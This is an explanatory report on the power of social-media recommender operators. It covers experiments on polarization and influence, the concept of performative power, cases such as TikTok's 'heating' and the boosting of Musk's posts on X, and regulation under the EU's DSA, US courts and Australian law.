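*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that more partisan video recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. The researchers wanted to test YouTube's reputation for leading viewers step by step to more extreme videos. They built a website that looked like YouTube and offered real videos, then made its recommendations more partisan for some participants than for others.

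*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from the University of Pennsylvania, tested short-term exposure, with participants watching for 23 minutes on average. A test that short can rule out a feed that radicalises people in an evening, but it can't rule out one that takes a year to do so. As in the earlier worked example of preference change, a short test reveals little about the lasting shift.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) used automated accounts instead of human participants. Researchers gave the accounts the viewing histories of real users, then had some of them follow only YouTube's recommendations. They concluded that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that the recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. But bots have no opinions,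 so the study could not measure changes in opinion, and the viewing histories may already have been influenced by years of recommendations.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform | What changed | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months, 2020 | Affective polarization | None detected |
| Meta project | Facebook | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 3 months, 2020 | Eight attitudes | None detected |
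| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks, 2023 | Views on policy and news | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| | | | | Party loyalty and affective polarization | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks, 2023 | Both of the above | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Fewer hostile posts | 1 week, 2024 | Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees |
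| | | More hostile posts | 1 week, 2024 | Warmth towards the other party | −2.5 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months, 2024–25 | Gap in warmth between own and other party | −1.5 degrees |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube | More partisan recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Political attitudes | None detected |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues measured a change in polarization of 0.027 standard deviations, but the smallest effect the 2020 feed experiment could detect was 0.032. If the chronological feed had reduced polarization on Facebook by the same amount, Guess and colleagues would probably have reported no effect.

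The outcomes also differ. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current news, while their result for affective polarization matches the Facebook result. If they had asked only about feelings towards the parties, they would have concluded that X's algorithm has no political influence.

The effect also depends on what the researchers removed or added. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain on the study by Piccardi and colleagues argues that changing how much people see of each political side often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. Two of the Facebook experiments seem to contradict this, because they reduced uncivil posts without changing anyone's attitudes, but they may have changed too few posts to have an effect. Uncivil posts were only about 3% of what people saw on Facebook in 2020, so halving them changed one or two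 posts in a hundred. On X, Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten in a hundred, from the feeds of people they had selected for seeing plenty of politics.

The feed people started with probably explains part of the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. It cannot explain why re-ranking certain posts shifted opinions, since the people in those experiments had also long used algorithmic feeds. Long exposure to an algorithm therefore doesn't make people immune to later changes in their feed. Switching the algorithm off may also have had no effect because of what replaced it. On X, the chronological feed had fewer posts from activists but more than twice as many from news outlets, and the two changes might have cancelled out.

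None of these experiments could detect how ranking influences what people post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes this limit for the 2020 feed study. Even if ranking has only a small effect on individual users, it could therefore have a larger effect on a whole platform, though these experiments don't show that it does.

There is little evidence on whether changed opinions last once a feed goes back to normal. Stray and colleagues ran their final survey in January 2025, while the altered rankings were still running, and Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people who were still supposed to be on their assigned feeds. In the sleep-reminder experiment on the Chinese video platform, researchers measured late-night viewing for eight weeks after the intervention stopped, which was possible because the platform logged it automatically.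 To follow political opinions in the same way, researchers would have had to find the same people again and persuade them to answer another survey.

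## What it means that one party holds all the levers

Each field experiment estimates the effect of one change to a feed. An operator can choose among thousands of possible changes, apply one to every user overnight and see the result in its logs. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much influence this gives the operator.

### A formula for the operator's power

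Performative power is the largest average change in users' behaviour that an operator can cause by choosing among its possible algorithms:

P = max over *f* in *F* of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

*U* is the group of people under study, |U| is the number of people in it, and the sum runs over every person *u* in the group. *F* is the set of algorithms the operator could switch to. z(u) is what a person does under the present algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do under algorithm *f*. The function dist measures how far apart these behaviours are, and E averages over chance, because a person's behaviour can vary even in the same feed.

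Suppose an operator has two alternatives to its present algorithm, and the outcome is minutes of political video a day:

| User | Now | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Carla | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Dan | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Eve | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Average change per person | | 5 | 10 |

The operator's performative power is 10 minutes, the larger of the two averages. Algorithm B does not change total viewing, so anyone who looked only at the platform-wide total would think it had no effect.

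The effect of any single alternative gives a minimum for P. For example, the sleep-reminder boost shows that the Chinese video platform's performative power over late-night use is at least 14.75% of the usual amount. An operator has a separate P for each outcome, so the same platform may have much less power over how its users vote. A high P does not show that anyone is harmed, which Hardt and colleagues treat as a separate question.

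### How rivals and exits lower it

In one of the paper's models, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision from the algorithm, as when video makers adjust a video's length or title to get it recommended. The most they will spend on these changes is the difference between what the platform offers them and what they could get elsewhere. If a creator earns €1,000 a month from recommended videos and could earn €700 elsewhere, the operator can push her into changes that cost her up to €300 a month. If she could earn €1,000 elsewhere, the operator could not push her into any change that cost her money.

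In the model, each firm's power falls to zero when two firms offer identical services and users always take the better offer. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. A firm also has more power if it can treat each user differently, as algorithm B does in the example.

Real social networks are far from identical, because a user who leaves one cannot take with her her friends, her followers or a model already fitted to her tastes. The zero is therefore best read as a limiting case. Still, it suggests that letting people move their contacts between services would reduce an operator's power, even if few people did.

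Power also affects what an operator can gain. *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares an operator without performative power to a shop that has to accept the market price, because such an operator can only adapt its predictions to people as they are. An operator with a lot of power may do better by changing people, and long planning horizons create this same incentive in a recommender.

### One place down in the search results

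In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping services down in its search results and showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the dispute concerned how much a result's position affects the number of clicks it gets.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's help. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that, at each search, either left the results alone or rearranged them before they appeared. The extension chose at random, in about 40 milliseconds. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, nearly all on Google.

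When the top result swapped places with the second, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Two places down, it got about 16%. By this measure, Google's performative power is at least 0.27, meaning it can redirect more than a quarter of clicks with one small change. Where Google normally shows a shopping box, ads, boxes and a one-place demotion together cut the top result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result was listed first got the most clicks. But the result Google usually ranks first got more clicks in that position than the others did, so the ranking reflects what people want as well as influencing what they pick.

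The researchers approached the volunteers personally, but this matters less because the Commission found a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain. A more serious limit is that the effect may weaken over time. People click on the first result partly because Google usually puts a good one there, and they would probably lose some of that trust if an operator demoted good results for years.

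Unlike a page of search results, the feed on a full-screen video app shows only one item at a time. The operator therefore chooses which video starts, leaving the user to control only how long they watch it.

### Facebook's experiments on voting and mood

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of the feeds of about 60 million American adults. Most of them also saw photos of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) described the results in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*.

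According to public voting records, turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the photos than among those who saw no message, with a margin of error of about 0.33 points. The reminder without photos made no difference. The researchers estimated that the campaign produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends who had not seen the message.

Facebook later said that it had always run such tests neutrally, and nothing in the study suggests otherwise. But an operator could use the same tool selectively, by showing the reminder to vote only to one party's supporters. Each user would see an ordinary reminder or none. If the reminder raised turnout by 0.39 points among 5 million supporters, their party would gain 19,500 votes, enough to decide only a very close election.

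The other experiment involved 689,003 people and lasted a week in January 2012. Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group's feeds and some containing negative words from another's. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. Those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly fewer negative words.

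The study caused an outcry, mainly because Facebook had not asked users for their consent. Adam Kramer, the company researcher who led it, apologised for the way the paper had described the work and for the anxiety it had caused, and correctly pointed out that the effect was small. The study also measured only the words users wrote, and someone may write more soberly among sober posts without feeling worse.

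### Promotion by hand at TikTok

Facebook published both of those experiments itself, but TikTok's practice of "heating" became public through a leak. In January 2023 Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that TikTok staff could push chosen videos into people's feeds until the videos reached a set number of views. Her report drew on internal documents and conversations with current and former employees. It said TikTok had used heating to attract influencers and brands, and that some employees had heated videos they should not have, including their own.

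According to one internal document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok responded that it promoted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said that only a few US-based people could approve promotions in the United States, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in feeds.

These figures are compatible if the company counted videos and the document counted views. Heated videos would then make up one in 50,000 videos but receive one in every 50 to 100 views, so on average each would get 500 to 1,000 times the audience of the average video. The company's figure makes heating sound negligible, but it could make the careers of the creators whose videos are chosen.

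This evidence shows that boosting content required no engineer or new model, and that the operator's controls did not stop staff from doing it for their own benefit. None of it is evidence of political use.

### Musk's posts on X

In February 2023, a post by Elon Musk about the Super Bowl drew a smaller audience than a similar one by President Biden. The newsletter Platformer, citing unnamed employees, reported that Musk had engineers multiply his posts' scores by 1,000. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) put the reported number of engineers at around 80. Musk posted a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", force-feeding another, labelled "Twitter", which looked like an admission, but a few days later he called the reports of a boost false. Many users had noticed their feeds filling with his posts, so something had clearly changed, although the factor of 1,000 has not been publicly confirmed.

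Graham and Andrejevic looked for a second boost by comparing engagement with posts by Musk and by other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024. They found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped around 13 July, the day someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him.

| Change after mid-July | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
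| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

(The last column divides one growth factor by the other, for example 2.38 / 1.57 for views.)

Graham and Andrejevic stress the reposts and likes, but Musk's gain relative to the other accounts was largest in views. A ranking boost would produce this pattern, because it shows posts to people who are less interested in them. The same pattern would appear if someone as famous as Musk joined a presidential campaign and people who didn't usually read his posts looked at them out of curiosity.

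The timing cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better comparison would have been with other well-known people who endorsed Trump that day, such as the investor Bill Ackman. Popularity may also explain part of the effect without any special rule. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, a six-week audit with 120 automated accounts during the same campaign, found that X's feed concentrated on a few very popular users whatever the account's politics.

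X did not reply to a request for comment on the study. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* calls the findings preliminary, and Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can be sure without access to the company's systems. The evidence for the 2023 boost is much better because it comes from people who said they had seen the work done.

### TikTok under a new operator

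On 22 January 2026, a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over TikTok's American service, while users kept the same app. Congress had passed a law in April 2024 requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the service or face a ban, because lawmakers were concerned that China's government could obtain Americans' data or control what they saw.

ByteDance owns 19.9% of TikTok's US joint venture. Three managing investors, Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, together hold 45%, and most of the board is American. A memo by the House Republican Policy Committee says that the venture controls the algorithms, content moderation and the code. In September 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that ByteDance would keep the American business operations. If so, one company would run the feed and another would run the business that earns money from it.

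The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, gives the most detailed public account of the algorithm. It says that the venture is "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommender on American users' data, which it keeps in Oracle's cloud, and that ByteDance's staff may not access that data directly. The opinion takes these statements from a letter by the venture's own general counsel. The letter also mentions outside audits, but those cover privacy and cybersecurity, not what the algorithm promotes.

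Retraining replaces the model's predictions but not the score weights, boosts and filters. The new operator could keep or change all of these ByteDance settings, and the statement about retraining would still be true. The American log also began as a record of responses to ByteDance's recommendations, so ByteDance's influence probably carries over into the new model.

The opinion concluded that a 2022 law against TikTok on government devices no longer applied, because ByteDance no longer controls the app. Masnick (2026) objects in *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* that the law bans apps from any entity "owned by" ByteDance, which still has a large stake, and that people are using the same app the government had called a security threat. The White House budget office accepted the opinion, and in August its director, Vought (2026), told federal agencies in *Rescission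 of M-23-13* that they may use TikTok again.

In contrast to the letter, the new privacy policy loosens a limit on access to user data. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) reports that the 2024 policy let other companies in TikTok's corporate group access user data remotely only "as needed", and that the 2026 version drops those words. The change does not show that any of these companies has used the broader permission.

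### What audits found before and after the transfer

The main evidence from before the transfer comes from *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which reports 323 experiments with automated accounts that imitated users of different politics. According to Truthout's summary, *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests* (2026), TikTok's recommendations leaned conservative whatever preferences the account had shown.

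ByteDance ran TikTok's algorithm at the time. The algorithm's lean toward conservative videos could have come from a deliberate setting or from those videos holding people's attention better. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, published in Springer Nature Communities, notes that the same team's earlier study of YouTube found a lean to the left. The two companies could have opposite political aims, but different tastes in their audiences would explain the results just as well.

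Days after the transfer, users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts against the immigration agency ICE and posts on other political subjects. The company blamed a power cut at an American data centre. Reason (2026) noted that posts by the National Football League had also shown zero views, which is hard to explain as political censorship.

In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, Guinaudeau, Rutherford and colleagues counted posts containing particular keywords before and after 22 January. Both political and non-political posts fell to almost nothing around the outage on 25 January and then began to recover, which fits the company's explanation well. The researchers told New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) that TikTok could still have removed or hidden a small number of posts without affecting the overall trend. They also could not investigate reports that the app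 blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages, which outsiders cannot access.

Their study tested for sudden censorship and would not detect a gradual change in what the retrained recommender favours. Repeating the 2024 audit would be the obvious next step, but it is becoming less useful as a baseline. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a study whose title reports "poor reproducibility and short-term validity" in audits of TikTok. The 2024 election videos are also out of date, so a new result could differ because of changes in the operator's choices, the news or users' behaviour.

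### Chollet's closed loop

In March 2018 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that control over a feed amounts to control over people, in posts reproduced in National Herald's *Google staffer’s Twitter appeal to not help Facebook’s scary AI research*. Facebook, he wrote, can measure everything about its users and also choose what information reaches them. A system that can both observe and act can run an optimisation loop, in which it measures a person's present state, adjusts what she sees, and measures again until she holds the opinions or does the things its operator wants.

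Chollet's essay *What worries me about AI* adds that a record of a user's likes and clicks lets a company build a psychological profile of her that is more accurate than her own view of herself. It also describes ways the operator can influence her. For example, if she posts an opinion the operator dislikes, it can show the post mainly to people who will attack it. After a few such experiences she may stop posting that opinion, and perhaps stop believing it.

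Each part of this loop exists. The open question is how strongly the feed acts on people:

| What changed | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google's top result moved down one place | Its share of clicks | 43% to 24% |
| One boosted sleep reminder per user | Late-night viewing | +14.75% |
| X's algorithmic feed switched on for seven weeks | Views on policy and news | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Most hostile posts removed from X for a week | Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees out of 100 |
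| Facebook's voting message with friends' photos | Turnout | +0.39 percentage points |
| Fewer positive posts on Facebook for a week | Positive words written | about −1 in 1,000 |

Operators have great power over what people click and watch, and much less over what they believe or do elsewhere. Chollet wrote that Facebook's experiments had controlled users' moods and decisions. This greatly overstates the results if he meant the mood and voting studies. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* similarly objected at the time that he underestimated how hard it is to change people's minds.

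In his defence, none of these experiments ran the loop he describes. The researchers made one or a few changes and measured the result, whereas his operator would keep adjusting until something worked. The table therefore gives minimum values, which a determined operator could presumably exceed.

How well an operator can learn to influence a user depends on the feedback it gets. A recommender optimised for clicks gets feedback within seconds and can learn what works on one particular person. Learning what changes one person's opinions can take far longer. Suppose a woman's warmth towards the opposing political party varies by about 10 degrees from week to week for reasons unrelated to her feed, and the best available change to her feed would add 2 degrees. The operator would need about 400 weekly answers with the change and 400 without to find out whether it works on her, which would take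 15 years. The same test is easy across a population. If people's answers differ by about 25 degrees, two groups of 2,500 users are enough, and a large operator could test hundreds of changes at once.

An operator can realistically use a closed loop, measuring users' responses and adjusting recommendations to match, to steer each person's habits of use and the average opinion of large groups. Steering an individual's beliefs would need either much larger effects than anyone has measured or a good way to measure her beliefs without asking her. The operator would probably use her posts and likes, but optimising for those might change what she says in public without changing what she believes.

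Chollet thought Facebook uniquely dangerous. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* quotes his reasons, including its opaque feed and its record of experiments on users. The Verge found the distinction weak, and it looks weaker now that most large apps open on an algorithmic feed. YouTube, which his employer owned, also had both halves of the loop. According to *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs*, he still thought AI that chooses information for people could be useful if people designed it well.

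### What holds operators back

Users notice when a service gets much worse. An experiment on Bing that featured in the Google Shopping case had to stop after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their own changes small for that reason. Users' ability to notice protects them against clumsy manipulation, but hardly at all against an item being moved one place in a list.

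Employees can expose what an operator does more easily than they can prevent it. The public learned about TikTok's "heating" (manually boosting selected videos) and Twitter's 2023 boost to Musk's posts because staff talked to reporters. By then, other employees had already carried out the instructions, and changing a single weight takes very few people.

Advertisers can punish an operator, but only for what they can see. In November 2023 Apple, Disney and IBM stopped advertising on X after its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed an antisemitic post. He swore at departing advertisers on stage and kept control of the company. A listed company with many shareholders would probably have given in sooner.

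The most dependable limit on operators may be that they do not control their systems precisely. The celebrity clips that told people to go to sleep kept them awake. Facebook wanted friendlier conversations in 2018 and got angrier posts, and X ran its recommender for some time without noticing that data on mutual follows was missing. An operator that wanted to move opinion on a tax bill could easily produce a backlash, but it could also measure the backlash and try something else. Imprecision therefore protects people less the longer an operator keeps trying.

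### Why a small tilt is hard to see from outside

An operator could slightly raise the scores of all posts that favour one party, so that these posts make up 21% of what people see instead of 20%. Someone who views 400 posts a day would then see four more of them, a change no user could notice.

An auditor with automated accounts has a better chance, at least in theory. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she needs about 25,000 posts from each side of the change, which a hundred accounts could collect in a day or two. But the share also rises and falls with the news. If it typically differs from its average by three percentage points on a given day, she needs about 140 days on each side of the change, or nine months in total, however many accounts she runs. The operator will have changed many other things in that time.

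The operator can settle the question much faster with a holdout group, which sees the same news on the same day. An outsider has no such group, and comparing different kinds of users does not help much. If young and old users, or left-wing and right-wing accounts, all get 5% more of the favoured posts, the differences between them look almost the same as before.

Other apps are poor baselines for judging what a platform shows. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites both sides of a dispute over one such comparison. In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram and concluded that posts on subjects sensitive for China's government were underrepresented on TikTok. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute called the comparison misleading, partly because Instagram is years older and had collected posts about events that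 predate TikTok. TikTok then restricted the tool that supplied the hashtag counts.

There is also no agreed neutral baseline for measuring a feed's tilt. If 60% of the videos people finish come from one side, a feed that showed both sides equally would favour the other side relative to what people finish. An auditor can show that a feed leans, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but to attribute the lean to a decision, she has to know what the feed would have contained without that decision.

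Even with the operator's full log, analysts may be unable to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the person's history. *Performative Prediction* explains that this can happen when an algorithm always makes the same prediction for people with the same history. Random exploration helps here too, provided the operator also records the system's predictions.

A tilt can also outlast the setting that caused it, as the sleep-reminder campaign showed. An operator could boost one side's posts for a month before an election and then remove the boost. An inspector arriving the following week would find nothing unusual in the code.

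## Who can check or limit the operator

Outsiders can inspect an operator's code only if the operator publishes it or a law forces it to open its systems. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, so it is the best test of how much disclosure achieves.

### What X's code releases reveal

The code that X published in January 2026 disappointed researchers who had hoped to study it. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it a "redacted" version of the algorithm that only appears to allow outside audits. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking, could not reproduce X's feed because the release lacked the trained model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University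 wanted to see the training data, since biased data can bias the model regardless of the rest of the code.

X's August release met some of these objections:

| Missing in January | After the August release |
|---|---|
| Score weights | X has published them |
| Rules that limit a post's visibility | X has published code for them, and is testing a tool that shows users the labels on their own posts and accounts |
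| Some thresholds | Still missing |
| Training data | Still missing |
| The trained model in use | Still missing |

*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X wants people to be able to find out for themselves whether the platform is limiting their reach. Its new tool covers filters and penalties, but an author who finds no label still doesn't know why few people saw her post. If the model predicts that hardly anyone will engage with the post, it ranks just as low as it would under a penalty, and no label appears.

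The weights have already helped check one of the company's claims. The company claimed a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but the boost turned out to be fourfold.

Even so, nobody can calculate a post's score from the weights alone. Suppose an auditor suspects that X favours one party's posts. She knows that a predicted reply has a weight of 5, but not whether the model gives a typical post from that party a 1% or a 3% chance of a reply, which would add 0.05 or 0.15 to its score. The bias could come entirely from those predictions. Thickstun told Engadget that neural networks make more and more of the decisions, and that even the company's engineers don't fully understand them. Outsiders therefore learn less from a code release as an operator replaces written rules with training.

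Without releasing its model, an operator could narrow this gap by letting auditors submit invented users and posts and see the resulting scores. The auditors would still have to trust that the scores came from the same model that serves real users.

Disclosure also helps people who want to game the ranking, and X cited "security reasons" for withholding the weights in January. Users still wrote long threads of advice based on that release. In one, which had more than 350,000 views, the writer promised that X would reward conversation, but Thickstun said nobody could conclude that from the code. The August weights are a much better guide. The weight of 20 on copying a post's link, for example, gives every user who wants more reach a reason to ask followers to copy links.

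### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, places legally binding duties on operators of recommender systems. The table lists the main ones. All but the duty to state parameters apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Duty | What the platform must do | Levers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stated parameters (Article 27) | Explain in its terms which criteria matter most for recommendations, and why | Score weights, but only in words |
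| A feed without profiling (Article 38) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use a profile of the user | Training data about the individual |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess how its recommender contributes to risks such as harm to mental health, and reduce them | Potentially all |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give data to regulators and to researchers they approve | None directly, but it lets outsiders check the rest |

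The duty to state parameters is rather weak. A platform can comply by writing that it considers what people watch, like and share, which doesn't help readers predict their feeds. A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological. It could be a list of the most popular videos in the country, which may be popular because the algorithmic feed promoted them.

Researchers could check the operator more effectively if they had access to its data, especially the results of its own experiments, because a log of what users did under one ranking does not show what they would have done under another.

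The European Commission enforces these duties against the largest platforms. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*, SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* and MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) report most of the following steps:

| Platform | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|
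| X | Deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 |
| X | Risks from its recommender | Investigation since December 2023, extended in January 2026 |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
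| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Finding of a breach, July 2026 |

The only fine in the table did not concern how X ranks posts. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The older investigation does concern ranking, and the Commission has extended it to cover X's move to a recommender based on its AI model Grok, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

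The February case against TikTok is mostly about interface defaults. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications alongside the personalised recommender. SCL reports that the Commission wants TikTok to switch off features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, so the fine could reach about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

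### TikTok's assessment of its own rabbit holes

The November case concerns the feedback loop. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission provisionally finds that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

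*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses TikTok's 2025 report under the DSA. In that report, TikTok calls the risk of rabbit holes "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even if every video follows its rules. But it gives a single rating to a broad category that also includes overlong use and social comparison. The rating is medium-high before TikTok's countermeasures and medium after them, and readers cannot tell how much rabbit holes contribute to either.

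TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion models", which are meant to keep the feed from showing a series of similar videos on a sensitive theme. The company does not say how much repetition they allow. If a teenager watches 200 videos a day, a limit of one in twenty would still allow 10 videos about dieting a day, and one in five would allow 40.

TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that the risk has fallen. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether dispersion works. A relevant measure would be how many similar videos users get after watching one, with and without dispersion. TikTok could presumably measure this with an A/B test.

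Operators must assess the risks of every method they have of influencing users. The weakness of letting them assess their own risks is that they choose the measurements, and the regulator may need years to show that they chose the wrong ones. The investigation of X's recommender began in December 2023. Between August and December 2026 alone, X changed the weight it gives to "not interested" at least four times.

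It is also harder to prove a case about ranking than one about content. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) discusses the separate investigation of Grok, which X users had prompted to produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. She asks what anyone can expect of the DSA in more contested cases if the Commission cannot enforce it in this one. A case about a feed that shows someone too many lawful videos about dieting would be much more contested.

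### American courts and the question of whose speech a feed is

In the United States, families and local authorities have sued platforms over addictive design. Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, can block some of these claims. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, let families sue Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat over a lack of parental controls and tools for limiting screen time. She ruled that Section 230 blocked their claim that algorithms promoting compulsive use were a design defect, but they could still argue that the companies should have warned them.

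In August 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that TikTok's recommendation of a choking "challenge" was the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. A ten-year-old girl had died attempting the challenge after TikTok recommended it to her.

Companies could resist regulation by arguing that the American constitution protects their feeds as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that a platform is expressing itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The court did not decide whether this is also true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. A company's decision to promote or filter posts because of their message might therefore have more protection than its decision to rank posts partly by predicted viewing time.

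### Australia's choice of default feed

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government announced draft legislation in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*. It would require platforms to notify every new and existing user and let them choose a default feed, either with personalised recommendations or with posts from accounts they follow. The release sets neither feed as the default, although *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the plan as making algorithms opt-in. The communications minister, Anika Wells, also said that the algorithm would not be "opt-in" by default, as Rintoul reports in *Social media laws*.

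Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The maximum penalty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) reports that the law also aims to let Australians sue platforms whose design or operation has harmed them.

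Australian users will have to wait to choose their default social feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the government has announced a 12-month transition, and that the minister has yet to write the rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but open on recommendations again the next day, whereas the new choice would persist. In the Australian Government's *Press conference Canberra* in September, officials promised "genuine and enduring choice".

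The choice determines which accounts' posts appear, but not their order. A platform could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted replies and still comply, unless the minister's rules forbid it. Adults also get little protection beyond this choice. Michael Davis, a legal researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, noted in a commentary for UTS (2026) that the draft's duty to protect people from harmful design features, including recommenders, covered only children. For adults, the minister can require tools such as an opt-out, which Davis called cumbersome.

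The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls the law a "blank check for political censorship" and promises to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador made a similar objection to the law's vaguely defined harms. The censorship concern has some merit for the wider duty of care, since a platform facing a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe, but it hardly applies to the choice of feed, which removes no posts and leaves the decision to the user.

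### What a chronological feed costs its users

Americans say they prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. A rule requiring chronological feeds would therefore displease many of the people it affected most.

Heavy users may like the algorithm because it serves them well, or they may be heavy users because it holds their attention. The survey cannot distinguish these possibilities, but it helps explain why operators and the public disagree. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that people claim to want a non-algorithmic feed but engage less when they get one. Engagement totals give heavy users many times the weight of other users. If the heaviest users are a tenth of all users and do 69%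 of the viewing, as in the earlier example of unequal training data, then weighting the survey answers by viewing shrinks the chronological feed's lead from 20 points to about 3.

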